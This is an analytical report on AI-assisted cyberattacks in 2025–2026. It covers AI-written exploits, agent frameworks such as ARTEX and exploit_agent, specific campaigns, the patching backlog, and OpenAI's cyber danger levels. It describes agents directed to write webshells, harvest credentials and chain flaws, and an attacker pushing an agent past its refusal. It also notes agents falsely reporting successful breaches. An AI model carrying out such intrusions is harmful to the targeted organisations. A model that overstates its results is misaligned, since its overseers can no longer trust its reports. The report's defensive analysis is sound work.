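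Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Well-known criminals had planned together to use it in a mass attack. The exploit is a Python script that bypasses two-factor authentication on a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool, but the attacker must already have a valid username and password. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

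Google inferred the AI's role from the script, without seeing the criminals' conversations with a model. The code had a tidy textbook layout, long explanatory notes and an invented severity score. Language models often write this way, and a criminal would have little reason to make up a severity score for a flaw that nobody had reported. This is strong evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

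Google based its conclusion that AI helped find the flaw on the type of flaw. The tool's developer had built in an exception that trusted something it should not have. Fuzzers look for crashes, and this mistake did not cause one. A language model can read the code and notice that the exception defeats the purpose of the login check. A careful human reader can too, so this part of the argument is less convincing, although Google has high confidence that AI helped with both discovery and exploitation. In any case, people planned the campaign and would have launched it.

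The same report covers agents that did more of the work but had fewer confirmed results. A suspected Chinese group used two agent frameworks, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. HexStrike chose which scanning tools to run next, and Strix searched for vulnerabilities and checked them. Google described no successful break-in. It also examined PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe to reach a goal set by the operator.

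### exploit_agent

By November, Google had a case in which nobody approved the attack. The exploit_agent framework, which turned patches into exploits, could combine several language models, some running locally and others supplied by outside companies, according to Information Age. Comments in Russian suggest that a Russian speaker wrote or operated it. Data on the server indicated that the operator was targeting French media, entertainment and education websites, so a person seems to have narrowed the range of targets even though the software attacked by itself.

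Kelli Vanderlee, the Google analyst, told Information Age that this was the company's first example of an attacker automating the sequence from finding a flaw to exploiting it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Her wording implies that some attacks worked. Craig Costello, the Queensland computer scientist, was more cautious, describing a system for getting from a published fix to "an attempted break-in". Google has not said how many victims there were or shown that the agent's exploits were the source of the stolen data on the server. The operator could have obtained the data with a stolen password or some other tool. Investigators might be able to settle this by comparing the server's record of each exploit with the targeted website's logs.

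Google also found that many AI-generated exploits did not work as intended. Vanderlee expects attackers to tolerate these failures, because reaching more targets will probably make up for a lower success rate. The gang in the pump company example would tolerate them for the same reason.

Accounts of these cases can become more dramatic as they spread. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI incident database entry, summarises Google's September findings as "large-scale harm to organizations with minimal human involvement". The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated. Google's analysts had not seen attackers deploy a fully autonomous pipeline at that point.

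### ARTEX in South Korea

Many of the other public cases involve ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework in the FBI's November alert. A GitHub user called Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT. A planner breaks an intrusion into tasks for several agents, which run commands and share a record of what they find, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October because of the misuse, but copies and a paid edition remained available. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that this count does not show how many belonged to criminals.

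The FBI wrote that some intrusions had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours" (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) notes that these were the fastest cases, not the average. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, but the ARTEX attackers probably had easier victims rather than a better model. For example, the South Korean financial firms in the FBI's alert had not required a second proof of identity at login.

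In the South Korean campaign, an attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana banks. The theft exposed personal data on about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). The security company CrowdStrike found infrastructure linked to the campaign and summarised the case in its *Counter Adversary Operations*. Phillips reports that CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in China who wanted money.

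CrowdStrike based its view that the attacker spoke Chinese partly on the use of ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool. This is weak evidence, because anyone could download ARTEX. The Chinese-language prompts CrowdStrike recovered are better evidence. If one person did this, the case fits the prediction that agents let individuals do a team's work. But the thefts do not show how skilled the attacker already was, or how often they had to redirect the agents.

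South Korean police have also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. iAfrica reports that the suspects stole about 8.2 million records, mostly using ARTEX. A trial could produce unusually good evidence, since police can examine the suspects' computers and learn what they could do before they had the tool.

### ConnectWise and the difference between an attempt and a breach

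In October attackers exploited a compromise involving the Cloud Backup service of ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. They used application identities, which belong to programs rather than people, to try to enter the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 customers. According to iTnews, Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, and said that ARTEX had sped up the group's attacks. A company could have patched all its own software and still have been exposed through a supplier.

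Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication", meaning that the attackers tried to sign in to the 2,250 customers' systems. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) instead wrote that the compromise "enabled access to" those systems. iAfrica reports that Huntress, another security company, identified at least 162 compromised organisations, which is about 7% of the number attacked. The true success rate could be higher.

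The 162 breaches are serious, but how we judge the agent depends partly on what happened after each break-in. Ordinary software can already try to break into thousands of systems. The work that follows a successful break-in is harder, and the public figures do not show how many of the 162 intrusions went beyond initial access or who directed them.

### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's best-documented ARTEX case involves Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group it has tracked since 2021. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from a single control server. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. People picked the targets and set the goals, while the model chose the commands to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale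 and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator told the agents, in Chinese, to write webshells, extract administrators' passwords and look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's monitoring software, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The agents pursued several routes at once and tried another when one failed. At a pharmaceutical firm, an agent combined two web flaws to reach the company's cloud systems, then worked its way up to a senior administrator's account.

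The human operator contributed a lot to an intrusion at a Greek government body. The operator gave the agent a 2022 file from the organisation's mail server, and the keys in it apparently still worked. The agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read people's mail. It found settings for the organisation's remote-access system in one user's sent messages, then combined them with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak, to get into the internal network. The agent connected these pieces, but it relied on secrets that people had already stolen and on the organisation not having changed its keys in four years.

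CrowdStrike did not name the Greek organisation. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects the case to a break-in at the Greek foreign ministry, which the head of the national cybersecurity authority has blamed on a known Chinese group. Similar details make the connection likely, but CrowdStrike has not confirmed it.

Estimates of the number of victims differ greatly. CrowdStrike's report confirmed activity inside nine organisations, but the company told the news site CyberScoop that attackers had compromised about 140, including cases where it has only moderate confidence, The Vanguard USA reports. Nine out of 200 is a success rate of about 4.5%, close to the 5% invented for the attack on the pump company. A count of 140 would make it 70%, which would suggest that an agent can break into most organisations it tries. It is unclear how many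 of the extra 131 cases rest on the agents' own reports, which may be unreliable, since Claude's reports in 2025 included successes that turned out to be false. Amazon, whose decoy systems recorded agents that were probably running ARTEX, said it could not verify the agents' accounts of what they had done elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK.

The campaign was fast. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one intrusion, its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times AISI's total token limit for a run on The Last Ones. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $140, about the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Vapor Panda may have paid less by running models on its own equipment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target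 Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

Security analysts disagree about how skilled the attackers are. Rohit Nambiar of Google called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", slang for people who run tools they could not have written. He told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement, but he spoke before Google published its findings on exploit_agent. Meyers described Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group that could now target hundreds of organisations at once. If he is right, the case is mainly evidence that AI lets skilled attackers do more.

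### Whether agents help the unskilled

CrowdStrike's account of four earlier campaigns, from May to August 2026, better illustrates how skill matters. The attackers used Claude Code in all four, according to kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* (2026). A Russian-speaking group designed a seven-stage attack that a single command could start, and left the agent to choose how to break in. The group stole data on the corporate customers of an American software supplier. Another attacker targeted at least 15 medical organisations in Argentina and stole medical records from at least one. That attacker had one agent choose each step from a prepared plan and a second agent carry it out.

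An Indonesian attacker is closer to the novice in the FBI's warning. This person had limited technical training and gave Claude Code more than 800 sets of instructions, mostly collected from public GitHub pages. When the agent stopped trying to get past a defence, the attacker had to push it to continue. The attacker still compromised several Indonesian government domains and some private companies' systems.

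In that case, someone with little skill successfully used an agent against several organisations. It is unclear how much the agent helped, because amateurs were breaking into badly protected websites with other people's tools long before 2025. To judge that, we would need to know how well the sites were protected and whether the attacker had tried them before. CrowdStrike predicts that in the coming year, low-skilled attackers will run campaigns that previously required organised crime or a state.

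Experienced attackers may get more out of agents by using them only for tasks where agents save time. The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which Chinese-speaking operators broke in by hand through a database server. After two weeks of inactivity, they installed a tool that let an agent on their own server send commands to the victim's machine. Within two minutes the agent had secured its access and begun exploring. A few days later it moved across the network, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour, Help Net Security reports. The agent gained control of administrators' accounts three to four days after it started. exploit_agent automated the initial break-in, so an attacker could in principle combine the two approaches.

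ARTEX mostly exploits familiar weaknesses. The incident-response company Arete lists exposed programming interfaces, guest accounts with too many permissions and weak login checks. It also finds that ARTEX's activity is often easy to notice, for example because it creates accounts rapidly. Meyers told Korean reporters that the main threat was greater speed and scale, and that organisations could still detect the attacks if they monitored their systems around the clock. Both accounts support the sceptics' case for ordinary precautions.

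Infosecurity Magazine reports the FBI's observation that ARTEX is particularly effective against overlooked systems such as supplier portals, old services and staff apps. Human attackers may not have bothered to search all of these. The web application that Equifax forgot was one such system, and the pump company's ordering site is a smaller example.

### Attacks that would have happened anyway

CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over, according to The Vanguard USA. The total number of break-ins could still have stayed the same if existing attackers were switching to ARTEX. CrowdStrike may also have become better at recognising the tool. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike has published distinctive names that ARTEX leaves on a victim's systems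 so that others can search for them.

Some attackers could have reached the same victims almost as quickly without an AI agent. In December 2025, Chinese groups exploited a serious flaw in widely used web software within a day of its disclosure. CrowdStrike noted that attackers were already exploiting flaws this quickly before frontier AI was used in vulnerability research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026).

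To estimate how many attacks agents have added, researchers could compare groups that adopted them with similar groups that did not. In simple terms,

extra victims = victims after adoption − (victims before adoption × growth among the other groups).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the groups that adopted agents went from 100 confirmed victims a month to 300, while the number of victims of other groups rose by half. The adopters would probably have reached 150 victims a month without agents, so agents account for the other 150.

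This comparison needs several years of records that define a confirmed victim the same way throughout. It could still mislead if ambitious groups adopt agents because they were already planning to expand. CrowdStrike has followed Vapor Panda for five years, so it could at least check whether the group was growing before October. It has said that the campaign took the group into the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence sectors for the first time. Those who see a turning point would expect this sort of change in targets, although a spy agency's priorities can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

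Interruptions in access could also show how much attackers depend on a model. Anthropic cut off GTG-1002 in September 2025, and records from the targets in the following weeks might show whether the group stopped, continued by hand or moved to another model. Similarly, if intrusions slowed during a long outage at a popular model provider, but only among groups that used it, those groups probably relied on the model for something they could not easily replace.

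Attackers' own records can help measure how much AI agents add to what attackers could do alone. Programs such as Claude Code leave prompt logs on the computers that run them, and Cisco's threat-research team, Talos, has collected many from attackers. A log can show which problems a person could not solve alone and how often the agent solved them. But the logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so beginners probably look more common in them than they are. Decoy systems avoid that bias because they record everyone who attacks them. If Amazon kept the same decoys running for years, it could see whether total attacks were rising or agents were only replacing older tools.

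### The cases by degree of autonomy

The Vapor Panda case falls between two degrees because the operator left the agents to work but gave detailed instructions at several points. The table omits the South Korean bank thefts and the ConnectWise attacks because the number of victims and the speed of an attack don't show which steps people approved.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reports that members of a group it calls CL-CRI-1131 used Claude and GPT-4.1 to troubleshoot problems during their campaigns. It also reports that a server the group used in compromises in April and June 2026 hosted a chat program for talking to models.

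| Degree | Case | What the AI did | What people decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CL-CRI-1131, 2026 | Helped solve technical problems | How to carry out the intrusions | Compromises in April and June |
| 1 | Zero-day in a web administration tool, May 2026 | Probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit | To plan a mass attack | No known victims |
| 2 to 3 | Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Planned and ran commands, changed route after failures | Targets, goals and some detailed steps; supplied old keys | 9 confirmed victims, about 140 claimed |
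| 3, after a manual break-in | Educational institutions, reported November 2026 | Explored the network, took passwords and data | Targets and goals; broke in by hand | Control of administrators' accounts |
| 3 | GTG-1002, September 2025 | Most work from reconnaissance to sorting stolen data | Targets, exploitation, use of credentials, data to take | A handful of about 30 targets |
| 4, for the opening stages | exploit_agent, November 2026 | Found flaws from patches, wrote and launched exploits | How to build it and, apparently, which French sectors to attack | Number of victims unknown |

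## Whether defenders can repair software in time

The exploit_agent framework attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed, so a website that had installed the fixes was safe from its exploits. People who expect defenders to benefit in the long run are counting on such repairs to outpace attacks. So far, AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair.

### From a found flaw to a safe system

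If an AI model reports a flaw in the pump company's ordering software, someone has to reproduce it to confirm that it is real, and judge how much damage it could do. They then report it privately to the software's maker or, for open-source software, to its maintainers, the people who look after the code, often as volunteers. The maker or maintainers write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. The pump company remains vulnerable to the flaw until its staff install the fix.

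By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days. If a fix comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days after its release before publishing them, to give users time to install it, according to Anthropic, which follows the same policy. But attackers can learn from the fix where the flaw was, so its release puts users in more danger until they install it.

Online services mostly avoid this problem because a company that runs software on its own servers can repair it for every customer at once, without customers installing anything. Cloud providers often make these repairs without listing the flaw in the public catalogue, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

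### What AI has found and people have fixed

Partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source code between April and October. More than 33,000 of these flaws, about a quarter, are rated critical or high severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*. The numbers come from Anthropic and cover only some of the partners, so the total is probably higher. They don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed.

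Mozilla's results are more informative because they include repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

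Open-source projects have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic published these figures on 22 May for the flaws that Mythos Preview considered high or critical in more than 1,000 projects:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview estimated high or critical severity | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic assessed the finding | 1,752 |
| The flaw was real | 1,587 |
| The flaw was real and at least high severity | 1,094 |
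| Anthropic reported a flaw of that severity to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers fixed it | 75 |

Anthropic sent 175 of the 530 reports without checking them, because some maintainers had asked for the raw findings. Maintainers had fixed 14% of the 530, and 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported across all levels of severity.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to understand the data, and he rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had offered three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were already overloaded. The first explanation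 stopped applying in late August, when the newest of the 530 reports reached 90 days. Counting how many of those 530 now have patches would show whether maintainers were slow or could not cope.

Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only fixed flaws, so it may be a poor guide to how long the other 455 will take.

Companies that repair their own code seem to do better. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes, customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers. The comparison is rough because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws.

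### The PaperCut attacks

PaperCut makes software that schools, offices and libraries use to manage printing. In August 2026 attackers used two zero-days in the software to take over customers' servers. Days later an attacker using AI agents exploited the same flaws against customers that had not secured their servers. The timeline below combines accounts from Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026), Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) and GreyNoise, which studies attackers through a network of decoy systems.

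| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut warns that attackers are breaking into customers' servers |
| 28 August | PaperCut releases emergency patches, then a second set later that day |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The second attacker downloads PaperCut's warning and the software from before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 15:54 | The agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
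| 31 August, 18:39 | They take control of a first real server, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | They gain an administrator's control of that victim's Windows network |
| 1 September | PaperCut has a third emergency patch, because the first two do not fully protect customers |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The agents begin the mass attack and enter 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September | GreyNoise records the last break-ins of the campaign |
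| 10 September | PaperCut offers fully tested releases |

Nobody has shown that AI helped find the original zero-days. The evidence of AI involvement is much better for the later campaign, because GreyNoise could see the agents at work. They ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and took just under four hours to go from an empty workspace to a real break-in. They had some help, as the attacker directed them to search for exploits that others had published, and a public module for testing the flaws existed by 31 August. A person chose the campaign's purpose, and at 16:04 the software paused for permission to continue.

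The agents broke into at least 440 servers in 48 countries, 204 of them in education. They gained full control of the wider network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not followed up on every break-in. Gaining full control took them between five minutes and just under two and a half hours, and at one American high school it took seven minutes. At another target, an ordinary protection, a Cloudflare firewall, stopped them.

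A PaperCut customer that installed the first patch within hours still had a vulnerable server until it installed the third. The security company Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracked ran versions too old for any of the patches available at the end of August. PaperCut's first advice, to let only trusted addresses reach the server, was more useful to these customers because they could follow it before a patch existed.

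### How long a firm stays exposed

A firm is exposed from the time an attacker has an exploit until the firm installs the fix. If we count both times from the release of the fix,

exposure window = time to install the fix − time to write an exploit.

Suppose the pump company takes 30 days to install a fix and a skilled person takes 20 days to write an exploit. The company is exposed for 10 days. If an agent writes the exploit in four hours, the company is exposed for almost 30 days. A company that installs fixes in seven days would finish 13 days before the skilled person's exploit was ready, but would be exposed to the agent's exploit for nearly a week.

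On these figures, attackers would gain little more by working faster. Cutting the work from four hours to four minutes would lengthen the window by less than four hours, while the pump company could shorten it by 15 days if it installed fixes twice as fast.

With a zero-day, the time to write an exploit is negative because the attack starts before the fix comes out. If attackers start five days before the fix, the pump company's window is 30 − (−5) = 35 days. This explains how the average time to exploit a flaw could fall below zero, a Mandiant finding that GreyNoise cites. A few long-running zero-day attacks could pull the average down that far even if most exploits came later. GreyNoise also cites the research company VulnCheck, which found that about 29% of the flaws added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published. Quick repair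 could still have helped with the other 71%.

Google Cloud says the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from weeks to days in the second half of 2025, and thinks attackers' use of AI contributed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud Attackers Now Prefer Vulnerability Exploits Over Credentials, Google Cloud Finds* reports one of Google Cloud's examples, a web software flaw called React2Shell that several groups used to install cryptocurrency miners within 48 hours of its publication. CrowdStrike's observation about earlier attacks suggests that speed alone does not show that an attacker used AI.

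### Whether AI caused the rise in exploited flaws

Attackers are exploiting more zero-days than before. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a yearly review by Google's analysts, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, or about 8 a month in the last year. The average rose to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*.

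August accounts for much of this increase. If the monthly average from January to August was 11, the average from January to July was about 9.4. Even that rate would give 113 in a full year, more than the 2023 record. The underlying rise therefore looks real but modest, and August could be either the start of a steeper rise or one bad month.

Google counted 127 exploited flaws in 2025, about 11 a month, and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, about 18 a month. Zero-days account for roughly three of the seven extra flaws a month, and n-days for the rest. Google's researchers thought it "possible" that attackers were using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits more quickly. At least one attacker did this, in the PaperCut campaign, but Google's counts don't show how many others did.

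Part of the increase may come from defenders' use of AI. Software makers and researchers published 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited about one in 431 of those published that year. If attackers keep exploiting the same share as more flaws are published, they will exploit more of them even if their own tools don't improve.

AI also tends to find the kinds of flaws attackers want. Google's researchers found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. They think this is largely because researchers point AI at important systems. In one case, an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

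The discovery of many more flaws in Microsoft's products did not bring a matching rise in zero-day attacks on them, which is evidence against the most alarming interpretation. In the five monthly releases after Anthropic announced Glasswing, Microsoft fixed 167, 120, 200, 570 and 400 flaws, according to Brinqa, which sells vulnerability-management software. Before the fixes came out, attackers had exploited none of the flaws fixed in May, two of those fixed in July and one of those fixed in August. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily digest from Austria's computer emergency team, gives the same figures for August. Google's figures also cover other companies' products, so attackers may have gained more from programs that fewer defenders were searching for flaws. PaperCut would fit that explanation, but a single case can't establish it.

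Companies count flaws differently, so their totals should not be combined. Recorded Future listed 70 flaws for August, half of Google's total for eight months, because it counts both exploited flaws and "operationally weaponized" ones, for which somebody has built a usable attack.

### When attackers would have found the same flaw

Finding a flaw first does little immediate good if no attacker would ever have found it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. On average, the flaws stayed unknown to the public for almost seven years.

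The value of a defender's discovery also depends on what attackers do with the fix. Over one year, a simple estimate is

net benefit = (flaws attackers would have found × harm from each) − (fixes attackers turn into attacks × harm from each).

Suppose, with invented costs, that defenders fix 1,000 flaws. At RAND's rate, attackers would otherwise have found 57 of them, and each would have caused $1 million in damage before a fix existed. Releasing the fixes lets attackers exploit 20 of the flaws (2%) against firms that are slow to install them. Each of these flaws causes $500,000 in damage, because many firms are already protected. The fixes prevent $57 million in harm and lead to $10 million, for a net benefit of $47 million.

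If AI lets attackers exploit 20% of the fixes, the harm rises to $100 million and the work causes a net loss of $43 million that year. But AI should also help attackers find flaws for themselves. If they would have found half of the 1,000, the fixes prevent $500 million in harm and are worth $400 million after subtracting the same $100 million. The result depends on whether attackers get better at exploiting fixes faster than they get better at finding flaws. So far they exploit only a tiny share of published flaws, which favours releasing fixes. Each repair also continues to protect people after the first year.

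RAND made its estimate when people did most of the searching for flaws. Models from several companies may now find many of the same flaws, and Anthropic expected in June that many rivals would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The Firefox results suggest that model quality will make a large difference until then. Opus 4.6 found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox as Mythos Preview found two versions later, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. Attackers with a model like Opus 4.6 would probably have missed most of the 271 that Mythos Preview found.

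Defenders and attackers have found the same flaw in at least one known case. Google said in July 2025 that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities, had discovered a flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers knew about. Google's threat analysts had given Big Sleep clues, so this was not a chance rediscovery, but the repair clearly deprived attackers of a flaw they could have used.

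### Why repairs get stuck

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. They were already receiving an overwhelming number of poor reports written by AI. A convincing false report can waste hours, because the maintainer has to understand the supposed flaw before ruling it out.

Mythos Preview's reports are much better than that, but they still need checking. Of the 1,752 that experts assessed, 9% were not real flaws, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. At that rate of false reports, sending all 6,202 findings unchecked would have given maintainers about 580 of them. Anthropic's checks reduce the number of false reports but also delay the real ones. On 22 May, Anthropic still had 827 confirmed flaws to report to maintainers.

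False exploits cause similar trouble for the people who install fixes. The makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, released patches on 21 October 2026. Hundreds of supposed exploits then appeared that did not work. TechRadar reports that AI had probably written them and that defenders had to spend time checking them. The false exploits may also have slowed some attackers, who had to find out which ones worked.

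The number of genuine fixes also burdens defenders. Google's researchers recommend automating more repairs and starting with the flaws that attackers are using, which makes sense when attackers exploit so few. But even a public warning of attacks does not reach everyone. In late August, more than 8,300 servers running Gitea, a program for storing and sharing code, were still open to a flaw that attackers were exploiting, according to CERT.at.

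Some equipment will never get a fix, because its maker has stopped supporting it or, as happened after Heartbleed, has gone out of business. Owners can replace it, cut it off from the internet or limit what it can connect to. Anthropic recommends strict default settings, a second proof of identity at login and detailed logs partly because they do not depend on a patch arriving in time.

### Automatic patching

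AI can write fixes as well as find flaws. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs where the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and produced patches for 11.

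The contest shows that the whole process from discovery to patch can run without a person for at least some flaws. Organisers can easily score a patch for a flaw they planted, because they know what is wrong. A maintainer also has to decide whether the patch covers related mistakes and whether the project can accept the change.

Google uses Big Sleep to find flaws and another agent, CodeMender, to fix them, according to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. When Google introduced CodeMender in October 2025, it said the agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. That is about 12 fixes a month, but Mythos Preview has since found thousands of flaws.

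The PaperCut case suggests that writing patches faster would help less than it seems. PaperCut produced its first emergency patch within about a day, but researchers found ways around it, and the company did not offer fully tested releases until 10 September. An agent might have written the first patch in an hour, but someone would still have had to find what it missed and check that it broke nothing, and customers would still have had to install it.

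AI may save more work by catching flaws before software is released. Anthropic reports that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. A flaw fixed before release needs no private report, never becomes an n-day, and leaves the pump company with no patch to install. This helps only with new code, so the old ordering site still needs patches.

### What to measure

The most useful study would follow a fixed group of flaws found by AI until nearly every customer was safe. For each flaw, it would record the dates of the report, the fix and the first known attack, and how many installations still lacked the fix after a day, a week and a month. Huntress can see which versions of PaperCut its customers run, so some of this data already exists. Glasswing's partners could begin by publishing how many of their 129,000 flaws they have fixed.

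Measuring rediscovery requires a separate experiment. Researchers could give models from several companies the same code and computing budget, then compare their lists of confirmed flaws. A large overlap would mean that defenders are often fixing flaws that attackers would later have found. If the lists had little in common, defenders would be less likely to exhaust the supply of flaws, because each new model would help attackers find ones that earlier searches had missed.

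The results should be reported separately for software that updates itself, such as Firefox, and software that customers have to update, such as PaperCut. Firefox would probably do well and PaperCut badly, so an average would not describe either accurately.

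## How labs rate cyber danger and what they released

Firms like the pump company take weeks to install a fix, so a lab that finishes a new model has to judge how much damage attackers could do with it in the meantime. OpenAI's rules for judging this set two levels of cyber danger, High and Critical, and each commits the company to particular precautions. OpenAI applied both levels for the first time in 2026. That autumn, some Chinese developers instead tried to remove hacking skill from their models before releasing them.

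### OpenAI's two danger levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches a level if it meets either of that level's two conditions.

| Level | Conditions | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes limits on the scale of attacks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets", or by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Secure the model against theft, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against harmful actions by the model itself before using it widely inside the company |
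| Critical | Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, and apply safeguards during development as well as at release |

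A High model increases an existing danger. The gang that attacked the pump company could use one to attack far more firms in familiar ways. A Critical model creates a danger with no ready precedent, such as a small group that can break into military or industrial systems through flaws nobody else knows about.

The definitions leave "many" and "hardened" undefined, and OpenAI's plainer descriptions of the two levels are hard to tell apart. In December 2025 OpenAI described a High model as one that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. In September 2026 its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most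 powerful cyber tools* (2026). The two descriptions of exploit-writing differ mainly in the number of systems and the amount of human guidance, so two competent experts could test the same model and choose different levels.

The threshold for severe harm is also very high. WannaCry, which caused more than $4 billion in losses, would fall far below it. OpenAI says its safeguards also address lesser harms, but thefts from firms like the pump company would count as severe only if they added up to an enormous sum. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* gives more weight to who can attack. Its definition of cyber offence includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors.

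To rate a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds it has. Each automated test has a preset score, and a model that reaches it may have reached a given level. The company treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because attackers may later find better ways to use it. OpenAI may also ask experts to investigate.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's top leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

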